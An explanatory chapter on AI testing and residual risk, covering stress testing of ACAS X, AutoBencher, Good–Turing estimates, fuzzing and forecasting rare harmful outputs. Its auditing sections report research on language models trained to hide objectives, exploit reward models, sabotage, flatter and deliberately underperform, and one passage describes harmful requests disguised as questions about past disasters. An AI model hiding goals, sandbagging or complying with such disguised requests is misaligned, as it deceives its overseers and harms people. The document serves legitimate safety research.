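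One study applied the idea to 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition with tasks inspired by research on animals. In the 99 tasks analysed, an agent had to reach a reward in an open arena. The researchers expected small rewards, distant rewards and rewards behind the agent to be harder. All three were associated with lower success, but the correlations were weak, between −0.13 and −0.20. Distant rewards were also usually behind the agent, so it is hard to tell which of these two features caused the failures.

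The scales worked well for some agents and badly for others. One agent, Juohmaru, reliably reached rewards that were large and close. Another, Sparklemotion, had a similar success rate, but the reward's size and distance explained little about when it failed. It did fairly well when the reward was on its left and failed when it was on its right. Burnell and colleagues had listed left and right as irrelevant, and for all the agents taken together, the side hardly mattered.

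Including features that are irrelevant to the task in the analysis can help catch classifiers that rely on them, but testers can check only the features they have thought to record. A tester who rated road signs by size, distance and visibility would rate a large, clean, nearby white warning sign as easy on every scale, but a classifier that relies on yellow to recognize warning signs would still get it wrong.

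## Searching for failures instead of listing them

Testers who haven't thought of white warning signs could still use a search program to find the problem, as long as the program can change a sign's colour. To set up a search, the tester supplies a space of possible tests, a failure criterion, and a procedure that uses earlier results to choose the next test.

The sign company could start with a simulator that draws signs with any background colour, tilt, dirt, distance, lighting and fog. Ten settings for each of the six features give a million possible images. An image counts as a failure if the classifier's label differs from the sign the simulator drew. A search program tries some random images, keeps those where the classifier gave the correct label the lowest probability, changes them slightly and repeats. If the classifier relies on yellow, its probability for "warning" may fall gradually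 as the background fades, which leads the search towards white signs even if nobody suspected colour.

PGD does the same kind of search within an attack budget. The tester no longer has to name the failure, but still decides which inputs the program can search and what counts as a failure. If the simulator draws every warning in yellow, the program can't find the problem with white ones however long it runs. The search also depends on near misses. If the classifier stays 99% confident until the last trace of yellow is gone, earlier results don't help the program choose the next image, and it does no better than choosing at random.

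### The most probable path to a failure

When a system acts over time, a test is a sequence of events, and finding a sequence that ends badly is often too easy. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane too late for any software to avoid the crash. They therefore search for the most probable sequence that ends in a failure.

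Their method needs a simulator that contains both the system and its surroundings. At each step t the simulator is in some state s_t and receives a disturbance x_t, which can be anything random, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's decision to turn. A model built from data or expert knowledge gives the probability of each disturbance. The program looks for the disturbances that maximise

p(x_0 | s_0) · p(x_1 | s_1) · … · p(x_T | s_T)

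on condition that the simulation ends in a failure. It learns to choose them by trial and error, using a reward:

- at each step, log p(x_t | s_t)
- at the end, a fixed bonus if the system failed, or −d if it didn't, where d is how far it was from failing

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose two three-step paths both end in a crash. One has probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.01, and its logarithms add up to −4.6. The other has probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, which multiply to 0.00081, and its logarithms add up to −7.1. The first path gets the higher reward, although the first two steps of the second path are more probable. The program uses the miss distance d to identify which harmless simulations came close to a crash.

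Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined a failure as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The prototype was compiled software with a hidden internal state, so the search program controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. Replaying the same seeds reproduced the same flight.

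The program used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the choices it has tried. At a point s in the tree, it picks the seed x with the highest value of

Q(s, x) + c · √( log N(s) / N(s, x) )

Q(s, x) is the estimated total reward from choosing seed x at point s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, x) is the number of times the program has tried x at s. The second term raises the score of seeds that the program has rarely tried, and the constant c sets the weight of that term.

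The program found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 encounters between three. Ordinary random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. The aircraft started in positions likely to bring them close together, and the program then searched for the worst moves, so these figures are not collision rates. In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether a near collision was impossible or the program had failed to find one.

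Most of the failures had several causes. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude while turning towards each other, during the five seconds that a simulated pilot takes to respond. In some three-aircraft encounters, every aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three then got the same instruction and failed to separate vertically. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, so the program's rediscovery of it is good evidence that the method works.

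"Most probable" means most probable according to the disturbance model. Some failures involved a pilot suddenly climbing or diving towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues considered these maneuvers even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots receive earlier traffic alerts that the simulator left out. The simulated sensors had no noise, so the program couldn't find failures caused by bad readings.

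*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to driving. It replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which more efficiently found failures that were more likely to occur. It also called for a tighter definition of the events to look for. If every collision counts as a failure, the search may return many that no driver could have avoided.

### Searching for topics that models get wrong

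A tester can't describe every possible question to a language model with six settings in a simulator. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, search over short descriptions of topics instead, such as "important events in World War II". They treat benchmark construction as an optimisation problem, in which the tester states what a good benchmark would be like and a program looks for topics that fit. They define four goals:

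| Goal | Definition |
|---|---|
| Salience | The topic matters; for knowledge questions, its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views |
| Difficulty | 1 − the accuracy of the best model |
| Separability | The average distance between the models' accuracies and their mean |
| Novelty | 1 − the rank correlation between the models' accuracies and those predicted from older benchmarks |

Among the salient topics, the program chooses the one with the highest value of

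J = novelty + difficulty + 10 · separability

GPT-4 proposes five topics and writes 50 questions on each. It consults Wikipedia articles while writing or, for mathematics, writes code to calculate the answers, so it can set questions that it couldn't reliably answer by itself. The tested model answers without this help. GPT-4 then receives the tested model's accuracy on each topic and proposes five more topics that should be harder. After eight rounds, the program calculates J for every topic, and GPT-4 writes a larger set of questions on the topic with the highest J. A run costs about $15.

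The larger set is a sensible precaution. An accuracy based on 50 questions has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so the topic that looks hardest out of 40 may look that way partly by chance.

The table compares the resulting datasets with ones that people wrote.

| Domain | Novelty, human | Novelty, AutoBencher | Difficulty, human | Difficulty, AutoBencher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.103 | 0.440 |
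| Economics | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.056 | 0.321 |
| Science | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.400 | 0.475 |
| Mathematics | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.386 | 0.514 |
| Multilingual | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.606 | 0.113 |

Learning from earlier rounds made a large difference. When GPT-4 wasn't given the accuracies from those rounds, difficulty in history was only 0.257. The multilingual difficulty figures contradict the paper's statement that the improvements hold in all domains, so they may be a misprint.

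The search found weaknesses that broad averages had hidden. Gemini Pro ranked about sixth among the tested models on existing economics benchmarks but sixteenth on Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. OpenChat-3.5, a much smaller model, ranked about eighth on the benchmarks but second on Fordism. Those models are now old, and their successors may not have the same weaknesses.

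Li and colleagues also searched for kinds of harmful requests that models fail to refuse. On average, models complied with 38% of the requests that AutoBencher found, compared with 28% for HarmBench and 8% for XSTest, two existing safety benchmarks. Requests in one successful category disguised harmful intent as a question about a past disaster, and only the Claude 3 models resisted them.

Human checkers found errors in about 5% of AutoBencher's questions and answers, similar to the rate in human-written benchmarks. But a wrong answer key lowers a good model's score, so a search for topics with low accuracy will tend to favour those with more wrong keys. Topic descriptions can also be misleading. Both sample questions for the selected topic "Probability of two dependent events" concern independent events, such as a die roll followed by a coin toss. A developer who took the description literally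 would try to fix the wrong weakness.

### Blind audits of planted flaws

Nobody knows how many near collisions or weak topics there were, so the share these searches found is unknown. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a flaw and asking others to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to hide this. The training documents described 52 such flaws, including a supposed preference for answers that recommend films or give a country's population in brackets. Four teams then searched for this known unknown. They knew that the model had a concerning hidden objective but not what it was, and three of the four teams found it.

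With only four teams, this result is compatible with a true success rate between about 19% and 99%. People also can't play again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore replaced them with AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time, and it often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used the game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on other models. Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations at once and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person still had to read many suspicious transcripts.

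Methods that reveal a flaw in one model may also fail on another model with the same flaw. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes a replica of the reward-exploiting model built from a different base model. Asking the original model to continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person revealed relevant information in 11.4% of samples. In the replica, after training to resist interrogation, the rate was close to zero.

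### Detection rates of automated auditors

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses at the behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any was right.

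| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | The target continues many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | The target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | The auditor chooses the first words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | The agent reads conversations from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
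| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model writes a varied set of inputs. Without it, the first three tools were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent made little use of them. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, since it had no reason to claim to work for Anthropic. When the target model wrote the user's messages itself, it produced users who said they worked there. The agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

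Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, turns written scenarios into long conversations with a target model. In 41 of 64 runs, agents given transcripts of these conversations found models that defer to mistaken users, compared with 17 runs without the transcripts. But agents with transcripts were worse at finding models with strong views on animal welfare, succeeding in 37 of 64 runs compared with 60 without, because they relied on the transcripts and asked far fewer questions of their own. A company might therefore do better to run separate audits with and without the transcripts than to give one agent every tool.

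Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool's 58% therefore depends on the mix of models tested. Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier than in a real audit, where developers would have to investigate the nine wrong ones.

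A human auditor can still add a lot to an automated search. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 transcripts, which the auditor used to classify all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. It had usually detected the sabotage in individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The saboteurs were not trained to hide their behaviour, so we can infer little from this result about ones that do hide it.

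Hidden underperformance may be harder to catch. The UK's AI Security Institute had one internal team create models that deliberately underperform in tests and another team try to detect them with ten methods. Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify them.

### What searches miss

A search can produce clear evidence of a failure that its criterion doesn't detect. One AuditBench model becomes increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery and gave the wrong answer. Conversely, an agent may find a real flaw that Llama already had but get no credit under AuditBench's scoring because nobody planted that flaw.

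A model that generates tests can also have blind spots. In preliminary trials, GPT-4 tended to propose well-known topics, which were too easy. Showing it accuracies from earlier tests helped, and Wikipedia articles filled gaps in its knowledge, but it still had to come up with the topics. If the tested model learned from similar text, both models may be weak in an area that the generator would not propose. Petri's default scenarios have a similar limitation because they mostly concern high-stakes sabotage and cover a fairly narrow range of situations, though people can edit them. Using several unrelated models to propose tests would probably reduce the overlap in weaknesses, but most large models train on much of the same web text.

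Detection rates for planted flaws may be higher or lower than those for natural flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make a planted flaw easier to find than one that developed gradually. But they also trained their models to resist questioning, which may make planted flaws harder to find than the many natural flaws that come without such training.

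Some planted flaws also show up only weakly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before testing a new detection method. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B, the model without the planted flaw. Only 7 of the 13 passed, and the new method worked on all 7. If an auditor found nothing in the other six, the reason might partly be that there was little to find. AuditBench's main results come from larger models, which all showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

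Researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of. A 58% success rate on 14 planted behaviours doesn't mean that the tool would find 58% of a new model's flaws, for much the same reason that success on withheld shifts doesn't automatically carry over to unknown ones. Anthropic reports that its agents also found unplanned behaviour in Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into a state of "spiritual bliss". Such tools can therefore find odd behaviour that nobody planted, but nobody knows how much they missed. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that the model has none, unless the tester can say how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed.

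### When a discovered failure becomes a test

Once the sign company knows that its classifier misreads white warning signs, the failure is a known known, and the company can save a few hundred images of these signs and test every later version on them. Software engineers call this a regression test, because it checks that an old fault hasn't returned. In AutoBencher's formula, a dataset's novelty falls to zero when it joins the older benchmarks, because those benchmarks then predict its results perfectly.

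Some failures are hard to save for retesting. In adaptive stress testing, the same seeds reproduce a flight only while the system behaves as it did before. If an update makes an aircraft turn earlier, the simulator may draw different disturbances from then on. When the new version avoids the collision, the tester can't be sure whether the update fixed the fault or only changed the disturbances that had exposed it.

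Developers can also train on the failures they find. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that worked on ten such failures in language models. It cautions that evaluations like Petri are only proxies for misalignment in real use, and that nobody tested whether the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks. The sign company could test its repair on white signs kept out of training, but this would show only whether the repair works on other white signs.

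Saved failures are a misleading measure of progress. Suppose a search finds 40 images that version 1 of the classifier gets wrong. Version 1 scores 0% on them by construction, so version 2 will look better if it gets even a few right. If it gets 30 right, it scores 75%. But a search that started from version 2 could also collect 40 failures, on which version 2 would score 0% and version 1 might score 75%. Counting the new failures found each year is unreliable too, because a better search program finds more failures in an unchanged classifier.

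It is fairer to compare two versions of a system by searching both for failures with the same program and the same effort. Lee and colleagues did this for ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS. They ran two simulators from the same seeds and rewarded the search program for making one system fail while the other stayed safe. They searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each. ACAS X failed where TCAS didn't in 28 of the 27,000 paths, and TCAS failed where ACAS X didn't in 39. These failures came from 10 separate encounters for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS, which is a more informative count because several paths could start from the same encounter. ACAS X also had between 17% and 54% fewer near collisions than TCAS in ordinary simulations of much larger sets of encounters.

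## Estimating the risk of failures that testing has not found

A search program can show that the road-sign classifier misreads white warning signs, but it can't show how often drivers will encounter failures that no search has found. To estimate that, testers have to draw inputs at random from the conditions in which people will use the system. They can use the results to estimate the residual risk, which is the probability of failure in use that remains after testing. This estimate can include failures that nobody has described, but only if the situations that cause them are about as common in the test as in use.

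### The rule of three

Suppose the company photographs 3,000 signs at random along the home country's roads, and the classifier labels every one correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 0.1%, because a classifier with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000. A single failure in the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%.

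Testers can use this rule without a list of possible failures. If one sign in 500 had an odd feature that always made the classifier misread it, a random sample of 3,000 photographs would have only about a 0.25% chance of including no such sign, even if no tester had imagined the feature.

The trials have to be independent. If the 3,000 photographs show only 100 different signs, 30 times each, and the classifier gets a given sign either always right or always wrong, the company has effectively run 100 trials, and the bound is 3%. The photographs also have to be new. If engineers fix every mistake and rerun the same photographs until the classifier makes no mistakes, the clean result comes from the repairs and doesn't support any bound.

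### Counting the kinds seen once

Most tests do find failures, and the company will then want to know how often a new kind will appear. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed an estimate for events that have never occurred before, and The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* connects it with their work on the German navy's Enigma machine. If n₁ is the number of kinds of failure that appear exactly once in n trials, then

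P(the next trial shows a new kind of failure) ≈ n₁/n

Suppose the classifier makes 32 mistakes on 1,000 random photographs. Branches hide the sign in 14 of them, low sun washes it out in nine and snow covers it in four. Each of the other five mistakes has a cause that appears only once, such as a reflection in a shop window. The Good–Turing estimate is 5/1,000, so about 0.5% of further photographs from the same roads should show a kind of failure that the testers haven't seen.

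The formula can be explained by choosing one of the 1,000 photographs at random and treating it as the last. It would have shown a new kind of failure only if no other photograph shows that kind. This is true of five photographs, so the chance that the last photograph would have shown a new kind of failure is five in 1,000.

The result is an estimate, not an upper bound, and because it is based on a count of five, its standard error is roughly 0.2 percentage points. It also depends on how the testers sort the failures. The estimate rises to 3.2%, the whole failure rate, if they treat every mistake as its own kind (n₁ = 32), and falls to zero if they put all the mistakes under "misread sign" (n₁ = 0). The testers therefore have to settle on their categories before they look at the results, using a level of detail at which each kind of failure would need a different repair.

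### Residual risk in software fuzzing

Software testers use this estimate on a much larger scale. A fuzzer automatically generates inputs for a program, often thousands per second, and checks whether any exposes an error. A year of fuzzing without an error doesn't prove that the program has none. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to a survey of insects in a rainforest, where ecologists estimate from their catch how many species they have missed. Each input corresponds to an insect, and the program's behaviour on that input, such as the path it takes through the code, corresponds to its species.

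Counting behaviours instead of failures makes the Good–Turing estimate useful when there are no failures to count. An error that nobody has found would also be a new behaviour, so the probability of an error can't exceed the probability of a new behaviour. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, write this as a chain:

residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ coverage rate

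The discovery probability is the chance that the next input reaches any new part of the code, and the coverage rate is the expected number of new parts it reaches. For independent inputs, the rule of three already bounds the probability of an error, often more tightly than the discovery probability does. Testers can also use the discovery probability to judge whether more fuzzing is likely to reach anything new. Böhme's methods can extrapolate from it, for example to estimate how many more inputs a client would have to pay for to bring the probability of a discovery below 10⁻⁸.

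The Good–Turing formula can greatly overestimate the coverage rate when one input can reach many parts of the code. Lee and Böhme illustrate this with an invented program in which the 100th input enters a long branch for the first time. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the inputs that reached at least one element seen exactly once. Three of the 100 inputs did, which gives an estimate of 0.03. On eight real programs, this method's median error was one fifth that of Good–Turing. Using Good–Turing to decide when to stop testing would have wasted seven times as much time.

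Overestimating the remaining risk wastes time, but underestimating it gives false reassurance. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimates are systematically too low for greybox fuzzers, which use earlier results to choose later inputs. Such a fuzzer becomes more likely to hit a particular error as it learns, so an estimate that relies on its early inputs understates the risk. An engineer might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the risk level that the estimate seemed to show. In Böhme's earlier experiments, published in 2018, the estimates had fairly low bias across six programs and a cumulative 8.2 months of fuzzing with AFL, a popular adaptive fuzzer. The 2021 finding is still a good reason not to apply the simple formulas to any search that adapts, including one that learns from near misses to find AI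 failures.

Even a correct estimate of residual risk applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) interprets residual risk as the probability that an attacker finds a vulnerability the assessor missed, provided the attacker has no more resources and no better fuzzer than the assessor. A better-equipped attacker draws inputs from a different distribution.

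### What a shift does to the estimates

Write P(x) for the frequency of situation x in testing and Q(x) for its frequency in deployment. Suppose deployment makes no situation more than r times as frequent as it was in testing, so that Q(x) ≤ r · P(x) for every x. If fail(x) is the probability that the system fails in situation x, then

Σ Q(x) · fail(x) ≤ r · Σ P(x) · fail(x)

The left side is the failure rate in deployment, and the sum on the right is the failure rate in testing. With r = 10, the bound of 0.1% from 3,000 clean trials becomes 1%. To get back to 0.1%, the company would need 30,000 clean trials. The same factor applies to kinds of failure not seen in testing, so with the Good–Turing estimate of 0.5%, their rate in deployment could be up to about 5%.

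This worst case occurs only if every situation that causes failures becomes ten times as common. If snow becomes ten times as frequent but the classifier reads snowy signs well, the failure rate may barely change. The inequality also requires fail(x) to stay the same. If x is as vague as "a sign at night", fail(x) may be higher in the second country because its street lamps may be dimmer. The description of a situation therefore has to include everything that affects the result. Omitted variables raise a similar issue in Lin and colleagues' bound.

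If deployment contains situations that the test could never have sampled, P(x) is zero for them and no finite r exists. (A situation that occurs on the tested roads but happens to be missing from the 3,000 photographs causes no such problem, because the rule of three allows for bad luck.) If these new situations make up a share u of deployment, and r limits the frequency of all the others, the most that a tester can conclude is

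failure rate in deployment ≤ r · (failure rate in testing) + u

Suppose 2% of the signs in the second country are white warning signs, and there are none at home. With r = 10 and a tested bound of 0.1%, the failure rate could be as high as 3%. The company can calculate this only because it knows about the white signs. For an unlisted change, u is unknown, and the company can't learn it from more photographs taken at home. Without a limit on u, there is no bound on the failure rate, however many clean trials the company runs. An OOD detector could estimate u only from the unfamiliar inputs it recognises, and the impossibility results for OOD detection rule out a general guarantee that it will recognise unfamiliar inputs.

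### Driving tests and safety levels

Even without any shift, the rule of three requires very large tests when failures must be very rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would need about 275 million miles without a fatality, which is 3 divided by that rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 400 years and 8.8 billion miles, because the cars would first have to be involved in about 96 fatalities.

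The calculation also treats all the miles as samples from one distribution. If the fleet drives only in a dry city, its record can't be used to bound the failure rate in snow. A software update changes fail(x), so the earlier miles become weaker evidence about the new version.

Car-safety engineers therefore combine road mileage with other evidence. ISO 21448, an international standard, deals with hazards that arise when a vehicle has no broken part but its sensors or software can't cope with a situation. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

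| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Light fog in which the classifier reads every sign | White warning signs, once a search has found the problem |
| Unknown | An unlisted sign design that the classifier reads correctly | An unlisted sign design that it misreads |

Engineers look for unknown hazardous scenarios with methods such as long road tests and random simulations. When they find one, they can change the design or restrict where the car may drive. They then have to argue that the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptably low. For the unknown ones, they need an estimate of residual risk, which again depends on where the test miles were driven.

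Older safety standards set targets by level, with stricter ones for functions whose failure would do more harm. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) lists approximate hourly failure rates for these levels but warns that the standards involve much more than those rates. The table adds the failure-free time that the rule of three would require for each rate.

| Level | Approximate target, failures per hour | Clean hours for a 95% bound |
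|---|---|---|
| Lowest numerical target in aviation | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Lowest level for cars | 1 in a million | 3 million (about 340 years) |
| Highest level for cars | 1 in 100 million | 300 million (about 34,000 years) |
| Highest level in aviation | 1 in a billion | 3 billion (about 340,000 years) |

Lohn disputes both parts of the common claim that AI is brittle, meaning that it works very well within certain bounds and breaks as soon as conditions go beyond them. The best image classifiers of 2020 failed on more than one image in 100 even under familiar conditions. A classifier that processes ten images a second would need an accuracy of about 99.999997% to meet even the lowest numerical target in aviation. Lohn concludes that reliability is a more immediate problem for such systems than testing.

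One study found evidence against sudden breakdown by testing five networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ten kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, at ten strengths. Accuracy mostly declined gradually, although the pattern of decline differed between networks and kinds of damage. A tester could name and adjust all of these changes, so the results are weak evidence about a change that makes a shortcut fail. Li and colleagues later found much steeper drops in accuracy between neighbouring noise levels.

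Lohn suggests adding safety levels for OOD performance. A certifier would define degrees of unfamiliarity, from "near-distribution" to "very far OOD", estimate how often each will occur, and set an acceptable failure rate for each. This would force developers to state their assumptions about deployment. But the certifier would still have to estimate how often situations that nobody has described will occur. The certifier would also have to rank those situations by distance from the training data, which can be a poor guide to their difficulty.

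A system can also be more reliable than its parts. If two classifiers each misread one sign in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will misread the same sign only once in a million. But errors that are independent in ordinary tests may not be independent under shift. If the engineers trained both classifiers on the home country's photographs, both may rely on yellow and fail together on every white warning sign. Lidar or a map that records each sign's position would help more than a second camera classifier, since it would probably have different weaknesses. Lohn also notes that detecting an unfamiliar input helps only when the system has a safe alternative. Handing control to a passenger, for example, is not a safe alternative if the passenger is asleep or the car has no steering wheel.

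Some standards rule out such calculations for software. Lohn quotes the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, which states that the failure probability of a single software function "cannot be based on historical data". This claim is too strong when trials are drawn at random from a stable distribution, but it is a reasonable caution for a system whose surroundings will change.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

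A developer may test a language model on thousands of prompts and then deploy it to answer billions. After 3,000 harmless answers, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of harmful answers, which still allows a million in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore gets more information from each test prompt by estimating its elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows a given harmful behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has a p of about 0.001, but a test with one answer per prompt would probably record a pass.

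They then study how the highest elicitation probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows. They convert each p to a score ψ = −log(−log p) and assume that, among the highest scores,

log(share of prompts with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. Along the line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts increases tenfold. In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.001, so −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. Applying the same factor twice more gives a predicted p of about 0.006 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 0.02 for the worst in 100,000.

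Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. The overall risk can also be high when each p is small. If each of 100,000 prompts has a p of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

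*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly uses per-prompt estimates to forecast risk on new prompts. If a share F of prompts has a risk no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − F^n. The forecasts were reliable on paraphrased harmful requests, but the old and new prompts came from a random split of one collection, so they had the same distribution. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the distribution would not change. They write that they did not study distribution shift, and that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

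Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the forecast can be far too low even without a shift. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. They had only 44 test prompts for each forecast, fewer than Jones and colleagues, which made this a harder test of the method. Such errors can arise when a rare kind of prompt is missing from a small test but appears among the many prompts in deployment, because the line then describes only the common prompts.

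To address this, they change the model during training. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In one experiment, where users try to extract a secret password from the model, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 for passwords held out of training. It also made leaks far less likely.

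The researchers then took all the test prompts from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from four other families. Before training, the average squared error was 13.8, compared with 3.1 without this shift, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. Training reduced the error by a factor of about 59. However, they had trained on samples of the same four families, and they write that the experiment "does not test an unforeseen shift". It is evidence that developers can prepare a forecast for a shift they can sample.

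Better forecasts also do not prove that a model is better. In the first training runs on real prompts, the forecasts improved greatly, but the models that the researchers checked answered ordinary prompts mostly with asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence for their method. A gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and its models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

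### Monitoring after release

Once people use a system, its developer can sample the situations that arise. This removes much of the guesswork about r and u, at least for the recent past. The sign company could send a random sample of photographs from customers' cars to human reviewers every week, then recalculate the failure rate and the number of kinds seen once. Similarly, Jones and colleagues propose that developers of language models track the highest elicitation probability among real prompts and forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk.

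Developers can also look for shift without checking any answers. In each of their tests on user prompts, Seegmiller and Preum used MAUVE, a score based on numerical representations of text, to compare 1,000 prompts from the training setting with 1,000 from the evaluation setting. A score near 1 means the two sets are similar. The table also gives the share of comparisons that a model lost or won against one trained on prompts from the evaluation setting. The rest were ties.

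| Change in the prompts | MAUVE | Lost | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | | |
| Later period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Different user group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Different region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

By this measure, prompts differed slightly less between user groups than between periods, but the losses between user groups were about twice as high. Part of the reason may be that both models in the comparison over time had trained on prompts from the earlier months. Still, a developer whose alarm relied on MAUVE alone could have missed the change in user groups. Reading the prompts helped explain the shifts. In the pairs that Seegmiller and Preum examined, later prompts tended to be longer and to specify a format, and heavy users often reused templates.

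A small measured shift doesn't rule out a severe failure. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. For example, if one prompt in a million is dangerous in a new way, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it, but 10 billion prompts will include about 10,000 such prompts.

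Monitoring also takes time to find a rare failure. Suppose a new sign design appears once in 100,000 photographs, the classifier always misreads it, and reviewers check a random 1% of photographs. By the rule of three, they need to check about 300,000 photographs for a 95% chance of seeing the design. By then the cars will have processed about 30 million photographs and misread about 300 of these signs. The problem may be found sooner if drivers notice the mistakes and report them.

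A gradual release limits the number of failures that occur while people investigate and fix the problem. Lohn lists this among the usual ways to gain confidence in a product, and developers of self-driving cars have used it by starting with small fleets in confined areas. He considers it less useful for nuclear power plants, where a single complete failure could do enormous harm. It is also less useful for any AI system whose first serious failure would be irreversible, because monitoring can detect a new kind of failure only after it has begun.
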